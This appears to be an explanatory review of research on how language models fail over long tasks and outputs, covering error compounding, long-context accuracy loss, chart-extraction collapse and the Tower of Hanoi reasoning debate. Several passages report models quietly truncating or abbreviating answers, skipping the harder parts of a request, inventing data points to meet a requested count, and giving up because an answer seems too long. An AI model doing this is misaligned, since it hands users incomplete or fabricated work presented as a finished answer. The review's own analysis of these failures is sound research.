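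Amit and colleagues report that reasoning models are also vulnerable to earlier mistakes, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues. But Amit and colleagues compared unedited answers, and a hard problem tends to produce both early and late mistakes. Their scoring also goes position by position, so one missing letter can make every later letter count as wrong. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they edited the histories, although they tested reasoning models from only one family.

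A model can also keep going from a wrong value without making any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number a series of 400 records with reasoning off. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers the model had written. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and did not correct it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

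Measuring step accuracy would not reveal this failure, since each number is correctly one more than the last. In the delivery plan, a single wrong position for truck 3 could likewise lead to a series of impossible lines. An accurate handoff would serve the same purpose as Serval's reminder.

Some agents repeat an action even after seeing it fail. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to make exactly the same tool call once the failed call and its error message were in their context. They repeated it token for token in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none beforehand. The call's presence in the context caused most of this effect, and the error message made little difference.

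### How many steps in one response?

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given them all at once. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six, but reasoning models managed many more.

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Error rate implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
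| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The error rates are only a rough guide because they assume constant accuracy. If a line of the delivery plan were as easy as one of these additions, GPT-5 would get all 200 lines right in about 98 per cent of attempts. These results are more than a year old and come from 20 to 50 attempts per model. Nobody seems to have published the same test for 2026 models, which probably do better.

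A sum is also a relatively easy test, because the order of the additions doesn't matter, so in theory a model can add many of the numbers in parallel. It can't do that with truck 3, because the truck's position after line 57 depends on the order of its earlier drives. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of two-by-two matrices to multiply, where order does matter. Models without reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices, while reasoning models again managed many more.

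Another test kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. No number of additions per turn was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, whereas Gemma3-12B did well with very small or very large turns and badly with those in between. Splitting a job into more turns of the same conversation therefore doesn't necessarily reduce errors.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

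METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has data on longer and more realistic tasks, and measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data about as well as the curve METR had used. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

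If the failure rate is constant, as the half-life model assumes, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that it is only a sixth to a quarter. As tasks get longer, success therefore falls faster than the half-life model predicts at first, and more slowly later. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

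That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and has a step accuracy of 98 per cent on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99 per cent, which by the formula gives a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps. But the agent would complete about 51 per cent of such tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. The failure rate within each task would be constant, but the overall rate would fall over time because most of the hard tasks would have failed early. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

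In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao then tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which the curves can't show. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first half. The largest part of the loss came from the longer lists the models had to consult in the prompt, though for one model these added only 144 tokens.

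So a long task can reduce accuracy before any errors have accumulated. If the same holds for the delivery plan, a call given only truck 1's packages could be more accurate from the first line than a call given all 40. However, Zhao's tasks are artificial, and the experiments cover only two models.

### Compounding in current models

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, tested six recent models on 105 tasks that involve using a computer terminal to get real software working. Most tasks have six segments, which the model receives one at a time in the same session, and a run ends when the model fails a segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 per cent. This 14-point gap compounded over six segments, so 47 per cent of Sonnet's runs passed all six, nearly three times GLM's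 16 per cent.

These figures illustrate compounding but don't test the formula. Huang and colleagues calculated the average pass rate from the share of runs that got through each segment, so raising it to the sixth power gives back the overall share more or less by definition. The segments also aren't independent. When Huang and colleagues removed a key step from the model solution to one segment, the next segment failed in 84 per cent of cases.

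| Model | Runs that completed the task | Average share of segments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% |

To complete six segments in 90 per cent of runs, a model would need to pass each one about 98 per cent of the time. The test did not include the most capable models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, but they also do worse as outputs get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, and so did Fable 5.1 when run in the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it was run in OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the software around a model can matter as much as the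 model.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways a task can be long. Its *work* is the number of operations it requires. Its *depth* is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the model has to read one result before it can choose the next command. In two existing collections of terminal tasks, models did worse on tasks with a lot of both, but not clearly worse on tasks with a lot of only one. The delivery plan has 200 lines of work but very little depth, because everything the model needs is in the prompt.

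## What happens when the input and the structured output are both long?

The trucks, packages and depots in the delivery plan's prompt fit on a page or two. Other jobs have much longer inputs. The firm might paste in a 30,000-token handbook for drivers, or ask for a table of every delivery mentioned in a year of emails. The model then has to find the right facts in a long input and keep a long output consistent.

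### Long inputs, short answers

Input length can lower accuracy even when the answer is only a few lines long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened the prompts for problems that models could already solve, without making the problems harder. They used school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming problems and a toy task of adding up three of 50 numbers listed in the prompt. They split each problem into the facts and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between them.

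A model might fail this test just because it can't find the facts. So Du and colleagues separately asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to copy the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent.

The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, though generally by less. They then changed the software so that the two open models could not attend to the filler, and the only difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's score dropped from 97 to 47 per cent on the addition task and from 57 to 7 per cent on the programming problems. In another version, they put the blank spaces at the start, so that the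 facts were right next to the question. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral. The researchers link these results to training, in which models get more practice with some positions in a text than with others.

Three commercial models mostly did better with blank spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task at any length, and Gemini's mathematics score rose. But Claude's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82 to 15 per cent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so Claude was probably failing to give usable answers. The paper's headline range, a drop of 13.9 to 85 per cent, therefore covers very different cases, and most of the large drops came from the two small models.

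Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant facts, then answers from a fresh prompt containing only those facts and the question. When the input included 26,250 tokens of irrelevant essays, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions from RULER, a standard test of reading long inputs. The method is a small decomposition into two calls, and the second call doesn't receive any fact that the first fails to copy.

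### Do 2026 models still have this problem?

They do, though the drops are mostly smaller. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or two to a prompt.

| Model | One problem alone | After Shakespeare | Two problems in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 67.0% |
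| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 52.8% |

The Shakespeare filler shortened the models' reasoning but didn't confuse them. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model identified the text as irrelevant and moved on. The average for gpt-oss-120b fell from 24,180 reasoning tokens to 11,876. Most of the missing reasoning was the part after a first candidate answer, where a model would normally check its work. To test this, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens off finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model continue from there. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21 per cent of the time without filler in the prompt, and 46 per cent of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler.

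The last column of the table matters more for the choice between one pass and several. The two problems were unrelated and the prompt was barely longer, yet four of the five models lost more accuracy than they did with the Shakespeare text. This is a good reason to give each part of a job its own call when the parts are independent.

The effect of input length also depends on what the model has to do with the input. In *LEAPS* (2026), models recalled facts about as well from 128,000 tokens as from 8,000, but their ability to track a changing state declined steadily. The delivery plan requires tracking state because the trucks keep moving. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others. Several models did well on basic tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, but all of them did far worse on harder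 tasks. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and they made least use of facts near the middle of the input.

Harder problems tend to have longer prompts, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), longer logical proofs needed more facts and therefore longer prompts, and a first analysis attributed nearly all of the decline in performance to prompt length. When the researchers kept the prompt the same and varied only the number of steps in the proof, they found that prompt length and number of steps mattered by similar amounts. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents did worse as a task required more interdependent repairs, even among runs with similar context lengths, so much of the difficulty would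 have remained with a shorter prompt.

### LongProc

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LongProc*, designed a benchmark that combines scattered input with long output. Each of its six tasks gives the model a procedure to follow and a fixed format to write in, and at every step only one next entry is correct. If $X$ is the input and $\pi$ the procedure, the correct entry at step $i$ is

$$y_i^* = \pi(X, y_1^*, \dots, y_{i-1}^*)$$

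An entry in the output can depend on any part of the input and on everything written so far. The scores don't rely on anyone's opinion of the text, because either the correct output is known in advance or a program can test the final answer.

| Task | What the model writes | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| HTML to table | One row for each item on a web page | Each row counts separately |
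| Pseudocode to code | One line of C++ for each line of pseudocode | The program passes its tests |
| Path traversal | Each leg of a route on which every city has one onward connection | Every leg is right |
| Belief tracking | Where a person and an object are after each event, and what the person believes | Every entry is right |
| Countdown | Each step of a search for a sum that makes a target number | The final sum is right |
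| Travel planning | Each step of a search for an itinerary | The itinerary meets every constraint |

The tasks come in three sizes, with outputs of up to about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Most inputs average 12,000 tokens or fewer, but the web pages for the longest tables average 38,000. All 23 models did worse as the output grew.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
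| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.6 | 57.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 57.5 | 22.0 |

The individual steps are easy. In path traversal the model only has to look up where each city leads, yet GPT-4o got 98 per cent of the shortest routes right and only 34 per cent of the longest. The scoring makes this drop steeper, since one wrong leg fails the whole route. But GPT-4o's score also fell from 87 to 66 on the web tables, where a wrong row loses credit only for that row. Ye and colleagues had team members try 35 of the longest problems from each of two tasks that those members hadn't helped create. They solved every Countdown problem and 91 per cent of the travel problems, compared with 69 and 14 per cent for GPT-4o.

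Some of the failures happened because the model ran out of tokens. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-70B finished only 51 per cent of the longest Countdown problems within its 16,000-token limit, but of the problems it finished, it got 92 per cent right.

Ye and colleagues also found that the error rate per entry generally rose with length, which the compounding formula doesn't predict, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fitted the formula on two tasks. Another test suggests that self-conditioning explains at most part of this rise. The researchers divided the path and belief outputs into quarters, gave the model the correct text before a given quarter, and had it write only that quarter. Models still did worse on the later quarters, even with no earlier mistakes to copy.

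Asking for a shorter output doesn't necessarily help either. When the prompt asked for only some of the items on a page, such as the action films, GPT-4o's score on the longest web tables fell from 78 to 53. The output table was shorter, but the model had to decide whether to include each item.

There don't seem to be any published LongProc scores for 2026 models. Current models can write much longer outputs than older ones, so they would probably do much better at 8,000 tokens, and the old scores are of little use for estimating their limit.

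### Instructions spread over a long document

In *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), ten models from 2023 and 2024 attempted even longer outputs, of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. One task was to design a skyscraper floor by floor, with shops on floors 1 to 9, a gym on floor 34 and a garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. Across the 16,000-token tasks, GPT-4o mini wrote 97 per cent of the required sections but followed only a third of the specific instructions. Models were worst at recurring instructions, like the one for gardens, and followed instructions less and less once an output passed about 4,000 tokens.

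A model's ability to read long inputs only partly predicted how well it did on this task. The correlation between its score here and its RULER score was 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000.

Diaries and skyscrapers are rather artificial, and realistic documents are hard to mark. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes marking easier by setting the correct answers before the model writes. For a sales report, a script generates a table of transactions, questions about it and the correct answers. The model has to write a report that covers all the questions, and the marker only has to look for the known answers. *LongWeave* has seven such tasks, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and outputs of up to 8,000.

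DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 23 models, but its average fell from 64 out of 100 for 1,000-token outputs to 42 for 8,000-token ones. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 62 to 31. The task most like keeping track of trucks was to simulate a machine that moves between three states according to a fixed table, and no model averaged more than 33 on it. A bigger context window didn't prevent the decline. Versions of two Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows did better than the ordinary versions up to 4,000 tokens of output, but worse at 8,000.

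Some of these scores depend on an AI judge, which is a weakness. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual judge with a smaller model, the score for one model's code repairs dropped from 47 to 4. The decline with length is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

### Reading a chart: slow drift and sudden collapse

A correctly formatted output can still contain the wrong data. In *ExtractBench* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google copied data from PDF files into JSON, a common format for structured data. In one subject area, 90 per cent of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5 per cent passed a check of their content.

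Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, studied this kind of failure point by point. They gave models a picture of a scientific chart and asked for the data behind it in YAML, another text format for structured data. The output lists the axes and their ranges, followed by a long list of coordinate pairs, such as [0.0, 0.1], for each series in the chart. A dense scatter plot needs hundreds of pairs, and each one counts as close to a real marker if it is off by no more than 2 per cent of the axis range.

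The researchers used 175 real charts from biomedical papers and 300 synthetic ones, for which they knew every data point. They tested four off-the-shelf models and a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had trained on 22,285 charts.

| Model | Change in accuracy, first to last quarter (points) | Collapsed outputs | Collapsed when the prompt set a minimum number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −12.2 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
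| Gemma 4 31B | −17.2 | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.2 | 42.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on charts | −13.0 | 62.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | −22.4 | 71.4% | 77.3% |

These figures are for real scatter plots. In the first column, accuracy falls gradually over the course of the output. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 61 per cent of the points in the first quarter of the output were correct, against 49 per cent in the last.

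Goel and colleagues tested two explanations for drift that don't involve the model getting worse as it writes. The first is that human annotators had marked only some of the points in dense real charts, so a correct point could count as wrong. But accuracy also fell by 5 to 9 percentage points on the synthetic charts, where the answer key was complete. The second is that the right-hand side of a chart is harder to read, since models write points from left to right. To test this, the researchers mirrored the data in synthetic charts, so that the points a model would normally write last came first. On charts with a single series, the same points were 6 to 24 percentage points less accurate when the model wrote them late. All five models showed the effect, though mirroring also moves the points to the other side of the picture, so it doesn't completely isolate writing order.

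In the other failure, which Goel and colleagues call *collapse*, a model abruptly stops following the image partway through and writes points in a pattern of its own. It may repeat a block of points, copy an earlier series, fill an area with an evenly spaced grid, or increase both coordinates by fixed steps. The program they wrote to detect these patterns flagged none of the 300 correct answer keys, but it flagged one output in which all 109 points were right. The rates in the table therefore measure suspicious patterns, not proven errors.

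Collapse can begin early. In the typical collapsed output from the chart-trained model, it started within the first 8 per cent of the points, which would be by line 16 of the delivery plan. Someone who checked only the end of a long output would misjudge where the collapse began.

Asking for completeness raised the collapse rate of every off-the-shelf model on real charts. The request was a sentence added to the prompt that gave a correct minimum for the number of points in the chart. Sixty of the synthetic charts had a rectangle with no data in it. GPT-5.6 Luna put nine points in these rectangles under the ordinary prompt and 651 with the added sentence.

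A schema check won't catch any of this. It tests whether a file has the right fields and values of the right type, and an invented point is a pair of numbers just like a real one. A check for repeated text will also miss an invented grid, because every point in it is different. Someone has to compare the points with the image to find the error.

Goel and colleagues looked for a cause in the chart-trained model's internals. As the output grew, the model's attention shifted from the image to the text it had already written, and the shift was sharper in collapsed stretches. However, attention didn't predict which individual points were wrong, so it is at best part of the explanation.

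Splitting the chart helped the model find more points but did not make its points more accurate overall. When the researchers divided each chart into 12 tiles and called the chart-trained model once per tile, it found 67 per cent of the real points instead of 48 per cent. Accuracy still fell within each call much as before, and the model wrote points for 49 of the 78 completely blank tiles.

The researchers also started the answer with 20 to 200 correct points and had the model continue from the same place each time. The length of this correct history made no detectable difference. In LongProc, by contrast, models did worse on later parts even after a correct history. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because LongProc's outputs were longer and its later quarters involve different steps as well as a longer history. But in the chart task, the problem seems to come from what the model itself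 has written.

None of the four off-the-shelf models is its maker's strongest, and Qwen3.8 Flash ran with reasoning off. There was no significant drift on real line charts, which need far fewer points.

### Six failures to look for

The failures in these studies fall into six kinds, and different checks find them.

| Failure | What it would look like in the delivery plan | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
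| Omission | Package 23 never appears | Compare the output with a list of everything it should contain |
| Contradiction between distant parts | Line 57 loads truck 3 at depot 5, but line 49 sent it to depot 12 | Run a plan validator, or recompute the totals in a table |
| Lost format | The commands turn into "then truck 2 collects the rest" | Have a program read every line |
| Repetition | Truck 3 drives back and forth between two depots | Search for repeated blocks |
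| Fabricated regularity | The plan loads package 21 at depot 1, package 22 at depot 2 and so on, wherever the packages really are | Compare entries with the source, and look for suspiciously even steps |
| Early ending | The plan stops at line 120 | Check whether the goal is met and whether the response hit the output cap |

Models often leave out part of the output, and the omissions are easy to overlook. Ye and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors on the longest web tables, and in eight of them the model had skipped rows or written only the first few. In *VAREX* (2026), some small models returned correct JSON with most of the fields empty. Xiao and colleagues sorted 1,233 Qwen3-32B failures into types. In the largest group, 30 per cent of the total, the model handled the easy parts of the request and skipped the harder ones.

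Contradictions come from losing track of something far back in the text. In LongProc, 19 of 20 belief-tracking errors by GPT-4o were wrong conclusions about where a person or object had moved. Once the model had the locations of two things, it seldom misjudged whether they were in the same room. In the skyscraper task, some models described the first few floors correctly and then departed from the plan.

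The clearest case of lost format is a financial form with 369 fields in *ExtractBench*. None of the leading models tested in early 2026 ever produced valid JSON for it. Small models can fail on much smaller tasks, and some of those in *VAREX* returned a copy of the blank form instead of filling it in. Lost format is at least the easiest failure to notice, because the next program can't read the file.

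Repetition varies a lot between tasks and models. In tests by Wu and colleagues, about 45 per cent of the long outputs were significantly repetitive, and a setting that penalises repeated words did little to help. Repetition accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the failures that Xiao and colleagues sorted.

Others could adapt the collapse detector's rules for spotting fabricated regularity, such as flagging eight points in a row with the same horizontal position and equal vertical steps. Deleting everything after the first flagged point cut the number of points that Qwen3.8 Flash had put in empty rectangles from 2,066 to 142. It also deleted real data, so the share of true points found on real charts fell by 12 percentage points. Having models check their own points was less useful, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B deleted correct and incorrect points at nearly the same rate.

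A model can end its output early because it abbreviates the document or because it reasons for too long. GPT-4o completed only 67 per cent of the sections in the 16,000-token tasks, fewer than the smaller GPT-4o mini, because it often gave a few examples instead of the full document. In 17 per cent of Qwen3-32B's failures, the model never stopped reasoning and left too little room for the answer. A firmer instruction to write every section might help GPT-4o, but it wouldn't free any space for Qwen3-32B's answer.

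## Did the Tower of Hanoi failures show a limit of reasoning or of output?

If a model leaves an answer unfinished, it can be hard to tell whether it couldn't solve the problem or just didn't write everything out. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. Critics replied that the study had mostly measured how much the models could or would write.

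### The puzzle and the collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of $n$ disks, the player must first move the other $n-1$ out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

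$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves in the answer and adds one. Eight disks take 255 moves, which is a little longer than the delivery plan.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size. A program replayed the moves, and an attempt counted as a failure if it contained a single illegal move. Solutions that took more moves than necessary still counted as correct.

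Claude with reasoning solved five disks almost every time. The reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to about zero. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18 per cent of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzle grew, but then used fewer near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers saw a similar collapse in three other puzzles, and concluded that these models don't develop reasoning that generalises to harder problems.

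### Does the answer fit?

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. A later version corrects one of the errors, and readers can check the reply's main objections without trusting the author.

First, a long list of moves may not fit in the response. The table assumes 10 tokens per move, as Lawsen does in the corrected version.

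| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? | Fits in 128,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No | No |

No model in the study could have output enough tokens to list the moves for 15 disks. Even the 300,000 tokens that Anthropic has allowed on its batch service would be too few. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped every puzzle with more than 12 disks. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) excludes any puzzle whose shortest solution exceeds the model's output cap.

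But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes up about 4 per cent of the 64,000 tokens, which Lawsen concedes is well below the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 of 255 with eight. The token limit can't have caused those mistakes, so it doesn't explain the collapse between seven and 12 disks.

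### Shortened answers, impossible puzzles and programs

A model can also stop well short of the output cap. Lawsen cites a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The scoring program would fail that answer as it would a wrong one. The early mistakes in the move lists are some evidence against this explanation too, although a list that skips from the first few moves to the last few would also contain an early illegal move.

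Lawsen's next objection is correct, but it concerns a different puzzle. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for four or more pairs, but the puzzle has no solution with six or more, so models were bound to fail those cases. They also removed those cases, and they point out that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. An answer that short can't have reached any output limit.

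The last objection is that a model may be able to give a correct method for solving the puzzle even if it can't list every move. Lawsen asked several models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compare a model that writes a program to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration.

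I think the disagreement here is mostly about what counts as reasoning.

A program that correctly generates the 32,767 moves doesn't show that the model could carry out the steps itself. Someone who needs the moves is still better off asking for the program, and tools also help more generally. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5's overall accuracy on their 44 tasks fell by 16.8 per cent without tools.

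The model failed even when the prompt included the algorithm, which suggests that carrying out the steps is the hard part. This fits the account of execution errors by Sinha and colleagues. The evidence is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, the other puzzle in that experiment, because the Checker Jumping algorithm was a trial-and-error search and the model still had to find the solution.

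A model can also misapply a rule even when asked for only one step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave o4-mini the strategy and the current position and asked for one move per call. With up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8 per cent on any step. Most of its mistakes were in choosing the move, and fewer were in recording the result.

### Is the collapse as sudden as it looks?

The graphs in this debate plot accuracy against the number of disks, which makes a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, the compounding formula gives it an 86 per cent chance of solving five disks, 53 per cent for seven, 28 per cent for eight, 8 per cent for nine and 0.6 per cent for ten. The chance falls between seven and ten disks only because the answer becomes eight times as long.

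In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 per cent. They argue that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. That doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that applies the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would also collapse abruptly.

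*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. Models had to write only the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises Shojaee and colleagues for overlooking mundane explanations, and the accumulation of random errors is a good candidate for one.

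When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always picked the most probable token, the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky random picks as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can be wrong.

A constant error rate can't explain all the results, though. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10 disks. A larger puzzle may reduce accuracy from the start, as Zhao found with longer tasks.

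### Solving the puzzle in stages

If models fail because the full list of moves is too long, asking for a few moves at a time should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten disks, ten times each. Each call gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves.

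Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, even though no single response had to be long. It also still used fewer tokens per call once the puzzle was too hard.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers didn't run Gemini in a single pass. They compared it instead with curves for Claude and DeepSeek that they estimated from the Apple team's graphs. Another is that splitting the puzzle makes the next move harder to find. In the standard solution, the smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. A model that has just written the previous moves can continue this pattern, but a model given only the position in a fresh call has to work out what comes next.

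In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a memory of the moves. This setup did worse and began failing at four disks. Most of these runs contained no illegal moves, but the two copies moved disks back and forth without making progress.

The River Crossing results were very different. On solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because it can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Gemini could therefore write a long answer when each step was easy to choose, and the original claim about River Crossing doesn't hold for this model.

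### One move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) first repeated the single-pass test with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. No response reached the limit, yet accuracy still collapsed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models, with or without reasoning. Truncation therefore wasn't the cause at these sizes, though the models may still have shortened their answers without reaching the limit.

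They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make each move through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet their performance collapsed with fewer disks than in a single pass. The models kept returning to earlier positions. With eight disks, about 40 per cent of the time they repeated a continuation they had already tried.

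Su and colleagues show that a model can fail even when it doesn't have to remember the position or write a long answer. Their results don't establish that working one move at a time is a bad idea, because both models ran without reasoning, each result comes from a single run, and the full history of moves stayed in the context, where it could encourage repetition. Meyerson and colleagues later solved 20 disks with a fresh call for every move.

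### Context anxiety

Some models do give up because they expect the answer to be too long. The software company Cognition coined the term *context anxiety* for changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limit. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Lost in Context* for responses in which a model writes that the full answer would be too long or impractical to give. They gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from two to 12 disks, and had another model search the reasoning for such remarks.

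| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Accuracy, 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

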